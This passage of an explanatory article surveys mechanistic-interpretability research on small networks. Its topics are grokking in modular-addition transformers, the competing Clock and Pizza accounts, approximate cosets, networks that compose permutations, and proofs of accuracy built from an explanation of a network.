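|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network had therefore built most of the wave procedure before its test results improved. Over thousands of epochs, it shifted smoothly from using memorised answers to using the waves, with no visible change in training or test loss. The remaining memorisation still spoiled its answers to new questions, and test loss dropped only as that memorisation disappeared. This is strong evidence that the network did not find the rule by chance when its test results suddenly improved.

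Weight decay probably drives the change. Memorising takes more weight for every extra question, while the rule needs the same amount however many questions there are, so weight decay favours the rule once the network fits its training set. Nanda and colleagues present this explanation as speculative, but their experiments support it. The network never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and in a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose. With modulus 53, which gives far fewer questions to memorise, the network didn't generalise with the original amount of weight decay but did with five times as much. With modulus 401, it generalised straight away.

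The amount of training data matters in the same way. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the questions hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately. Nanda and colleagues found similar results for ordinary addition of five-digit numbers. The network didn't grok when it constantly saw new random examples, but it did when they limited training to 700 examples.

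In a later review of his own work, Nanda warned against relying on grokking to understand how language models learn. He called it a "fragile and transitionary state" that appears only when the settings are just right and the network sees the same data repeatedly. The experiments on data and weight decay support this description.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the process differently in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They studied a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention heads, that adds modulo 23. They also found memorisation followed by two further stages, but in their account the memorised solution is already a distorted version of the waves, with many frequencies growing at once in every neuron. Test loss then drops sharply as weight decay removes all but the strongest frequency in each neuron. In the last stage, from around step 10,000, weight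 decay slowly raises test accuracy towards 100%.

This conflicts with the description of the transformer, whose key frequencies seemed to play no part during memorisation, but the two networks are different enough that both descriptions could be accurate. He and colleagues also found that their network first memorised the sums that appear in its training set both ways round, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its accuracy on training sums that appear only one way round fell to zero before it learned those too.

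### Why training arrives at waves

Waves can solve the problem, but that doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive them from the training data alone. It starts from the fact that adding 1 to *a* moves every correct answer along by one place, so the data for different values of *a* are shifted copies of each other. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such shift, since moving a wave along changes only its starting point.

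Wang and colleagues prove that if the weights start out small, these shifts determine the main terms that drive early training, and each frequency then develops almost independently of the others. Take one frequency in one neuron, and let *A*, *B* and *Z* be its strength in the weights from *a*, in the weights from *b*, and in the weights to the logits. When the waves in the three sets of weights line up, the growth of *A* is roughly

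rate of change of *A* = *C* × *B* × *Z* − λ*A*

where *C* is a constant and λ is the amount of weight decay. The equations for *B* and *Z* have the same form. If all three strengths start out large enough, each speeds up the growth of the other two and they take off together. If they start out too small, their products can't keep up with weight decay and they fade away. Weight decay therefore acts as a threshold that only some neurons pass.

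He and colleagues describe the competition between frequencies within each neuron as a lottery decided by the random starting weights. The frequency that starts with the largest strength and the best-aligned waves grows fastest and eventually dominates the neuron. This explains why a trained neuron usually has just one frequency, but not why the transformer as a whole kept only five of 56, because the whole network that He and colleagues studied used all 11 available frequencies.

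Wang and colleagues tested the threshold idea by giving 10% of the training questions random answers and varying the weight decay. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything, including the wrong answers, and got 0% on the test. With a little weight decay, it learned the rule but still memorised the wrong answers. At five times that amount, it learned the rule and ignored the wrong answers, and at ten times, it learned nothing. Most neurons shrank to almost nothing during training, and the few that grew were concentrated on one frequency, as the theory predicts. The mathematics only covers the period when the weights are small, so it explains little of the cleanup phase.

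### What the account leaves unexplained

About 15% of the transformer's neurons (79 of 512) fit the formulas less well than the rest. Nanda and colleagues left these 79 unchanged when they replaced neurons with formulas, so that test can't show whether the 79 neurons do something the account omits. The tests on the ten output directions include them, and suggest that anything useful they contribute reaches the output through the same ten directions as the other neurons' contributions.

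Nanda and Lieberum list some smaller puzzles. The embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the neurons don't use. One group of neurons is active on every input, so ReLU has no effect on them, and it isn't clear how this helps the network. In a longer training run, the network changed slightly around epoch 43,000, when it began to attend to the equals sign. Nanda and Lieberum analysed a copy from before that point and did not investigate the change.

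The analysis took a lot of manual work, and its methods suit this task in particular. Nanda has since written that the methods are not very useful on real models, although he hoped they would help explain how language models add. Other researchers have since studied that question. He also thinks people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model.

Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when a network would grok. They identified the key frequencies from the finished network, then used them to calculate restricted and excluded loss for the earlier copies. Excluded loss can be tracked without the finished network by calculating it for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest, but no known value of any of these measures marks when test accuracy will jump. The original network and the four trained from other starting weights had all finished memorising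 by about epoch 1,400, but they went through the later phases at different times.

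## Competing accounts of the modular addition networks

Nanda and colleagues found waves in every network they trained on modular addition, which seemed to support the universality hypothesis. Later researchers also found the waves but disagreed about what happens between the circles in the embedding and the circles in the output weights. If networks trained on the same sums do this step differently, researchers can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another.

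Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, every head gave all positions the same fixed weight, so the heads could add the inputs together but couldn't multiply them. Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles. The one with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock. The one with fixed attention used a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels.)

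### Adding two points inside the circle

Heads with fixed attention can only add the two points on the circle, coordinate by coordinate. The cosines and sines combine like this:

cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) = 2cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*) = 2cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

The result is an arrow from the centre of the circle with length 2|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. It points at half the angle for *a* + *b*, or in the opposite direction if the cosine is negative.

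On a 12-hour clock face, the arrow for 1 and 3 points at 2, and the arrow for 6 and 10 points at 8, directly opposite. Both pairs have the answer 4, since 1 + 3 = 4 and 6 + 10 = 16, which wraps round to 4. The arrows for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line. Assigning every point to the nearest line cuts the disc into thin slices, two opposite ones for each answer, which is where the name comes from.

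To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the half-angle and treat opposite directions alike. Absolute values do both, roughly:

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

The two sides agree at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and at 22.5 degrees they are 0.54 and 0.71. ReLU neurons can easily produce an absolute value, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). At each frequency, the logit for a candidate answer *c* is then approximately

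|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and the second is the Clock's logit. The first factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 6 and 10, and zero for 1 and 7, which are directly opposite, so their arrows cancel. The arrows also cancel for 2 and 8, which have a different answer, so the procedure can't distinguish the two pairs. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs that come closest.

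### Evidence for the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles in the fixed-attention network by restricting the embedding to two dimensions at a time. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in all the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. With only one circle, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain distances between *a* and *b*. Those distances depend on the circle's frequency, so a network that combines circles of different frequencies can answer correctly where a single circle fails.

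They also devised two measures to tell the procedures apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. The two responses should match under the Pizza, which starts by adding the embeddings. They generally shouldn't under the Clock, because it uses multiplication, and the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among questions with the same *a* − *b*, divided by its spread over all questions. A value near 0 means that the distance between the inputs almost determines the logit.

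| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the first three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The gradient result is weaker evidence than it looks, because fixed attention adds the embeddings by design, and the gradients would then nearly match for almost anything the later layers did. The distance factor is also hard to avoid in such a network. Zhong and colleagues prove that any combination of the waves that treats *a* and *b* alike contains cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). They therefore define the Pizza by this pattern in the logits and do not specify the exact circuit.

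Architecture alone doesn't determine which procedure a network learns. Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. At eight times the usual width, the researchers obtained a network that used Pizza even with fully ordinary attention, though it took several tries.

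Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. Among the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and they left those for future study.

### How the neurons double the angle

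Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP neurons carry out their part of the computation. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this for networks with fixed attention.

Most neurons in their main network work at a single frequency. The weights into such a neuron form a wave, and so do the weights out of it. Each wave has a phase, meaning the point in its cycle where it starts. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and that the phases of different neurons are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Leaving aside the length of the arrow, a neuron with input phase φ adds this to the logit for *c*:

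ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) × cos(*wc* + 2φ), where *s* = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2

The first part is largest when the arrow points in the direction set by the neuron's phase. The second part raises the answers at double that direction's angle. Opposite directions lead to the same answer because they differ by a half turn, which doubles to a full turn.

Adding up many such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle, with a height given by the formula at its phase and a width given by its weights. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum becomes an integral with an exact value:

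∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where φ runs over a full circle. The rough formula with two absolute values is therefore a coarse version of something that a wide layer can do much more accurately.

Yip and colleagues ran their main network on every input and found that the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. They also calculated an upper limit on the error without running the network. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at any point a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases, along with the small errors in the phase doubling, gives a limit of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This limit holds for all values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the work needed to compute it grows with the number of neurons, not the number of inputs.

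Any limit below 100% is informative, but this one is more than ten times the actual error. The calculation assumes that all the errors add up, and Yip and colleagues don't know an efficient way to account for those that cancel. The limit also applies to the approximation and doesn't guarantee how many questions the network gets right.

The pattern was common but not universal in their other networks. Of the 151 they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and 54 of those had roughly even phases by their test. The measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks.

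One result seemed to contradict the Pizza altogether. The Clock formula fitted the logits of the main network better than the Pizza formula did, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Its contribution to the logits is proportional to

−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For opposite inputs, cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) is −1, so this term raises the correct answer's logit where the Pizza contributes nothing. For inputs that are close together, it slightly lowers that logit. The combined logits therefore depend much less on the distance between the inputs and resemble the Clock's, even though the neurons mainly implement the Pizza.

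Zhong and colleagues had seen such double-frequency circles too, but removing them from the trained network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7%. They suspected that the extra circles help early in training and that weight decay later shrinks them. Their 99% fit also came from isolated circles, where the correction can't operate. Classifying a network by its logits alone is therefore risky.

### Approximate cosets and the number of frequencies

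*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general method. The proposed method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers with the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so it must be the number. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

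With modulus 66, a neuron at frequency 11 goes through a full cycle every six numbers, so it responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6, which form a coset. The modulus 67 is prime and has no such cosets. At frequency 11, though, numbers six apart are only a sixty-seventh of a turn apart, so the neuron responds to them almost equally. The paper calls a set of numbers that lie close together on the neuron's circle an approximate coset. In the proposed method, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding the logits finds the number that belongs to all of these sets.

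The paper supports this with fits to individual neurons. Before ReLU, nearly all neurons in the first hidden layer are well described by a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency. This held for transformers with fixed or ordinary attention and for MLPs (here, networks without attention). Replacing neurons with their fitted waves left accuracy unchanged over a wide range of training settings. In deeper layers of the transformers, the fits also required waves in *a* + *b*.

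The theory gives a figure for how many frequencies are enough. For *m* frequencies chosen at random and modulus *n*, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The highest possible score is *m*, so δ is the lead as a share of the maximum. To get a 10% lead with probability one half, a network needs four frequencies for modulus 113 and only eight for a modulus a hundred times larger. In trained networks, the number of learned frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli.

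The formula shows that a few frequencies suffice, but not why trained networks learn only a few. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every available frequency, and adding either an embedding or a second layer cuts the number sharply. The paper does not explain why. The pattern fits the network of He and colleagues, which kept every available frequency and has no trained embedding in their main experiments.

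The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem more loosely than its name suggests. With modulus 66, the networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which is good evidence for some connection. But they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't divide the modulus, and the theorem needs several exact cosets to determine an answer. The method also covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it doesn't specify how the neurons combine *a* and *b*.

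### Whether the Clock exists

Several of the same researchers soon made a stronger claim. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention compute the same thing, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

They start from neurons that compute a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and group the neurons by frequency. If the two waves have the same phase in every neuron, two numbers describe the whole group's values before ReLU. These are the coordinates of the arrow in the Pizza, so the inputs fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, it takes four numbers, a cosine and a sine for each input, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A Clock that had finished adding the angles before the MLP layer would put every input on a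 circle, which neither case allows.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the idea on two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons, and the two discs looked almost identical.

They then compared four architectures on a larger scale: transformers with ordinary attention, transformers with fixed attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that place them side by side. The main text puts the total at 703 trained networks across all four, while the appendix gives 703 of each. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most. If the two phases match, *a* should equal *b*.

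In both kinds of transformer, and in the MLPs that add the embeddings, most neurons were at or near *a* = *b*. In the MLPs that place the embeddings side by side, the neurons were widely scattered, as expected for a torus. On a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, where 0 means identical, the transformers differed from each other by 0.034 or less, and from the side-by-side MLPs by at least 0.17. Networks with up to three hidden layers gave similar results, with mostly discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers.

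This is strong evidence that the two published networks are more alike than their labels suggest, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of transformer don't differ at all. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated gradient symmetricity for their own networks, the two kinds differed by 0.775. They call this a "very strong difference" in their table, although in the text they describe the two kinds as very close under all metrics. They also found some neurons in the ordinary transformers that mix a wave in *a* + *b* with the simpler waves before ReLU. They conclude that attention multiplies the inputs there, but only weakly.

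It is also unclear whether the claim applies to the original transformer. The newer networks were all trained on 90% of the questions with modulus 59, whereas the original was trained on 30% with modulus 113. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised immediately when given that much training data, so the newer networks probably never went through a long period of memorisation. The appendix also lists 1,024 neurons per layer, twice the original number, and Zhong and colleagues had already found that wider networks are more likely to learn the Pizza algorithm.

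The argument also addresses a narrower Clock than the one Nanda and colleagues described. In Zhong and colleagues' version, attention does the multiplication, so the position of the sum is computed before the MLP layer. In the original account, the attention heads do only part of the multiplication, so finding a disc before ReLU doesn't contradict it. A more relevant test would be whether the original network's logits weaken when *a* and *b* are far apart on a circle. Nanda and colleagues explained 95% of the variance in those logits with no distance factor, but Yip and colleagues' 98% shows that such a formula can fit well even when the network implements a Pizza.

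### Two theories from 2026

The network of He and colleagues adds the vectors for the two numbers and passes the sum straight to its ReLU neurons. They describe their account as a full mechanistic interpretation, covering the whole procedure from input to output. They found the same phase doubling and even spread of phases as Yip and colleagues, and concluded that the neurons determine the answer by a kind of majority vote. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the noise varies with the neuron's phase and cancels across the group, leaving the part common to all the neurons, which favours the right answer.

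For the theory, they replace ReLU with squaring, which makes the cancellation easy to work out. A neuron with phase φ then contributes

(cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ))² × cos(*wc* + 2φ)

Averaging over evenly spread phases leaves three waves:

½cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ¼cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) + ¼cos(*w*(2*b* − *c*))

Summed over all the frequencies, this comes close to the ideal function, which is high for the right answer and equally low for all others, but it has two extra peaks, at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 3 + 5 with modulus 23, the right answer, 8, scores 5.25, while 6 and 10 score 2.375 each and every other answer scores −0.5. He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator function".

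The three waves can also be written as one product:

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the Pizza's logit with the distance factor squared. At least in this simplified version, the majority vote is therefore another description of the Pizza. This agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' result for MLPs that add their inputs.

In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) ask why the circles form. According to neural collapse, an influential theory of classifiers, training pushes the possible answers as far apart as it can, which would take 96 dimensions for modulus 97. Their network used two dimensions, with both the embeddings and the output weights on a circle. They calculate that spreading the answers out in 96 dimensions would lower the loss by at most a fixed amount, however large the modulus, while the added weight decay penalty grows in proportion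 to the modulus. The circle is therefore the better solution when weight decay is above a threshold, which falls as the modulus rises.

They explain grokking by the order in which the layers change. The output weights settle into a plane first. After that, the error signal that reaches the earlier layers lies entirely in that plane, and weight decay shrinks the part of the embeddings outside it. The embeddings line up with the output weights later, and the network can't generalise perfectly until they do.

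Tan and colleagues' theory starts from a single plane, so it may explain why each circle forms, but it doesn't explain why most networks have several. The original transformer used five. With only one circle, neighbouring answers get almost the same score, which is why the work on approximate cosets treats single-frequency solutions as possible but rare.

### Universality after the revisions

All of these accounts include circular representations, single-frequency neurons, and an output that scores each candidate *c* by a periodic function of *a* + *b* − *c*. Networks with trained embeddings usually use only a few frequencies. At this level of description, universality holds well except for the non-circular networks, which none of these accounts explains in detail.

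The accounts differ over the middle step, where the network turns two separate positions into the position of the sum. Attention can do part of the multiplication, or the neurons can double the angle of an arrow, and a second set of waves can hide this difference in the logits. The features the accounts share aren't enough to predict which questions a damaged network would get wrong. With one circle left, Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network failed on inputs that were nearly opposite each other, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention didn't depend on the distance between the inputs.

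## Networks that multiply permutations, and testing explanations by proof

The Clock and the Pizza differ in one step of a procedure that researchers otherwise agree on. Two groups that trained the same kind of network to combine permutations disagreed about the whole procedure it learned.

A permutation is a rearrangement. For example, if five objects are in a row, A B C D E, one rearrangement, *a*, swaps the objects in the first two places. Another, *b*, moves every object one place to the right and the last one to the front. Doing *a* and then *b* gives B A C D E and then E B A C D. Doing *b* and then *a* gives E A B C D and then A E B C D, so the order matters, unlike in addition. Five objects have 120 possible rearrangements, which makes 120 × 120 = 14,400 ordered pairs. For each pair, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing the first and then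 the second.

The network has separate embeddings for *a* and *b*, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and an output layer with 120 logits. Each neuron receives the sum of a number that depends only on *a* and a number that depends only on *b*, so any interaction between *a* and *b* must come from the ReLU.

### Matrices or cosets

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda start from the fact that a rearrangement can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers. In the simplest version, which is 5 by 5, the entry in column 1 and row 3 is 1 if the rearrangement moves object 1 to place 3, and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying two of these matrices in the right order gives the matrix for doing one rearrangement after the other. Mathematicians call a set of matrices with this property a representation. The proposed procedure has three steps:

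1. The embeddings turn *a* and *b* into their matrices.
2. The ReLU neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement.
3. For each candidate *c*, the output weights multiply this by the matrix that undoes *c*, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the trace, is the logit.

In the 5-by-5 version, the trace counts the objects that end up where they started. Undoing the right *c* puts all five objects back, so the trace is 5, whereas for a wrong *c* it is at most 3. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the cosine that Nanda and colleagues found in the logits of their transformer. The procedure they described is therefore a special case of this one.

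The main network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed used two representations. The "standard" representation is the 5-by-5 version with a redundant dimension removed, which makes it 4 by 4 and lowers every trace by one. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces the rearrangement and −1 if an odd number does. Traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, which matches the 16 entries of the standard matrix plus the sign.

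The ablations also supported the explanation. Removing the standard matrix of the combined rearrangement from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing. Replacing the neurons with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues found similar results in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups (a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, as rearrangements can). But 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights varied in which representations they learned and how many. The researchers concluded that the general procedure is universal but that its details vary from network to network.

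The matrix of the combined rearrangement is the only part of the standard neurons' activity that the procedure uses, but it accounted for just 11.3% of the variance in that activity. The separate matrices for *a* and *b* accounted for 77%. Ablation showed that the network doesn't need these separate matrices, but how ReLU neurons multiply matrices remained unexplained.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They argued that the neurons detect cosets instead. A subgroup is a set in which combining any two members gives a member of the set, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave object 1 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, such as all the rearrangements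 that send object 1 to place 3.

A neuron can test for this coset by comparing the place where *a* puts object 1 with the place from which *b* then fills place 3. Object 1 ends up in place 3 only if these are the same place. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the place where *a* puts object 1 and subtracts the value of the place from which *b* fills place 3.

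| *a* puts object 1 in | *b* fills place 3 from | Input to the neuron | Activation | Is object 1 in place 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| place 2 | place 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | yes |
| place 2 | place 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | no |
| place 2 | place 1 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 | no |

An activation above zero therefore rules out the coset, and the output weights favour the candidates outside it. An activation of zero is inconclusive, but a neuron with the opposite signs can detect the cases that this one misses. Of the 25 combinations of an object and a final place, 20 are false, and ruling them out leaves only the right answer.

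Stander and colleagues describe this as a complete reverse-engineering of the network. They compared every neuron in 128 networks with all 156 subgroups of the group of permutations of five objects. Almost every neuron responded to the cosets of some subgroup, usually with hardly any variation within a coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern did not change accuracy in 126 of the networks, but fewer than 1% of neurons lacked the pattern, so the test removed very little. Under a much stricter threshold, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still answered every question correctly, but accuracy collapsed in many other networks.

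### Why the same evidence fitted both accounts

If a neuron responds to where *a* puts object 1, its input from *a* is a weighted sum of the entries in the first column of the 5-by-5 matrix for *a*. With the values above, that sum is 4 times the first entry, plus 2 times the second, and so on. Measuring how much of the embedding consists of matrix entries will therefore give a very high figure, even if the network never multiplies two matrices.

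The logits can't distinguish the two accounts either. The trace taken after undoing a candidate *c* counts the objects that *c* and the right answer send to the same place. This is also the number of object-and-place cosets that contain both *c* and the right answer. A network that adds up evidence about cosets will therefore produce logits that look like traces, as Stander and colleagues point out. Ablations that keep or remove whole representations can't separate the accounts either, because under both, the important information lies in the same directions.

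Other evidence did favour cosets. The output weights of neurons that detected the same coset had an average correlation of 81%. For neurons that detected cosets of closely related subgroups, the correlation was about zero, even though these neurons often belonged to the same representation. The matrix account does not explain this difference.

Stander and colleagues relied most on interventions designed around their account. For instance, only a sum of exactly zero should indicate membership of a coset, so reversing the signs of both inputs to a neuron should do no harm, while reversing only one should severely hurt performance. The network behaved as predicted. But in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks have no exact cosets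 to detect, only the approximate ones proposed for modular addition.

| Change | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.9% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

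Every change had the same kind of effect. The interventions could have refuted the coset account but didn't. This is only weak evidence for the account, because networks that work differently also pass these tests.

### Proving how accurate a network is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a more demanding test of an explanation, which is to use it to prove that a network reaches some minimum accuracy. They tried this on a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no MLP layer, which outputs the largest of *K* input numbers. In the main experiments, *K* was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

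The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and nearly 500 times as much as a number smaller by five. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, accuracy stayed practically the same.

The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million of them. This proof gives an exact figure, but it uses no understanding of how the network works. It also becomes at least 64 times longer with each number added to the sequence.

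An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that some cases don't need separate checks. Gross and colleagues use the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it reads to prove that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. For example, the network must be right on 50, 12, 7, 30 if it is right on every sequence that has 50 as its largest number, ends in 30, and contains at most one other distinct number, either 12 or 7. An even shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers together, which is possible because attention depends mainly on size.

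| Proof | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The network is equally accurate in all three rows, but the accuracy that the proof can guarantee falls. Unlike an ablation, a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the most harmful values possible, and any sequence that can't be proven right counts as wrong.

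How much is lost depends on how well the proof handles these worst cases. If two quantities both depend on the largest number in the sequence, taking the worst value of each separately may combine values that never occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average part of one quantity into the other, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. They tried 102 proof strategies, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

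Small unexplained errors are harder to deal with, because they compound. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is very nearly a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and which is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern. A short proof would replace each of the four matrices with its main pattern and put a limit on what's left over. Each leftover is small, but the limit has to cover the case where they reinforce one another at every multiplication. (If four quantities can each be 10% too large, their product can be 46% too large.) The resulting limit was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

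Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors don't build up like this, but the proof was supposed to avoid that work. Yip and colleagues had similar trouble with their error bound for modular addition. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound. They suggest estimating what the errors typically do instead of assuming the worst case, as ARC, which funded the work, does in its mechanistic estimates.

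Their results still support judging an explanation by proof length and guaranteed accuracy. Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee also tended to be better for networks whose attention scores were closer to the single pattern. They couldn't shorten the proof for one part of the network, the copying step, and they don't know how it copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. However, they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from the proofs.

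### A fuller account of the permutation networks

Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. They found that the matrix and coset accounts both described the individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together.

Their own account starts from sets of points that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For the standard representation of four objects, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects, they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each place in the row. All the neurons that use this representation measure the points along one shared direction, which gives each place a height. The heights could be the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 from the earlier example. Each neuron computes the difference between two heights, as in the coset account. Their account adds that the network has a neuron,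 or a group of neurons, for each of the 25 combinations of object and final place, and that they all use the same heights and have equal total strength.

This is enough to show why the right answer gets the highest score. Each candidate *c* has a score equal to a shared constant minus five penalties, one for each object. The penalty for an object is the activation of the neuron that rules out sending that object to the place where *c* sends it. The right answer gets no penalties, because all five differences are zero. If a candidate wrongly exchanges two objects that *a* had put at heights 4 and −2, their penalties are ReLU(4 − (−2)) = 6 and ReLU(−2 − 4) = 0, so the candidate scores 6 less than the right answer.

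The same argument works for every wrong candidate. The same five heights appear on both sides of the subtractions, so the five differences always add up to zero. If the heights are all different, a wrong candidate has at least one nonzero difference, and therefore at least one positive one. The negative differences are as large in total as the positive ones, so counting both doubles every wrong candidate's penalty. This explains why the loss fell when Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value.

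The account also explains a puzzling result from *A Toy Model of Universality*. Networks learned the standard representation much more often than the sign-standard representation, although both use 4-by-4 matrices. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest set of points has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for sign-standard, so a full set of neurons has 5² = 25 neurons for standard and 10² = 100 for sign-standard. More generally, networks learn representations with smaller sets of points more often.

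To turn this into a proof, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that does the following:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network on a single question to find how far the right answer leads. The symmetry of the account guarantees the same lead on all 14,400 questions.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
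4. It counts a question as proved if the lead is larger than this limit.

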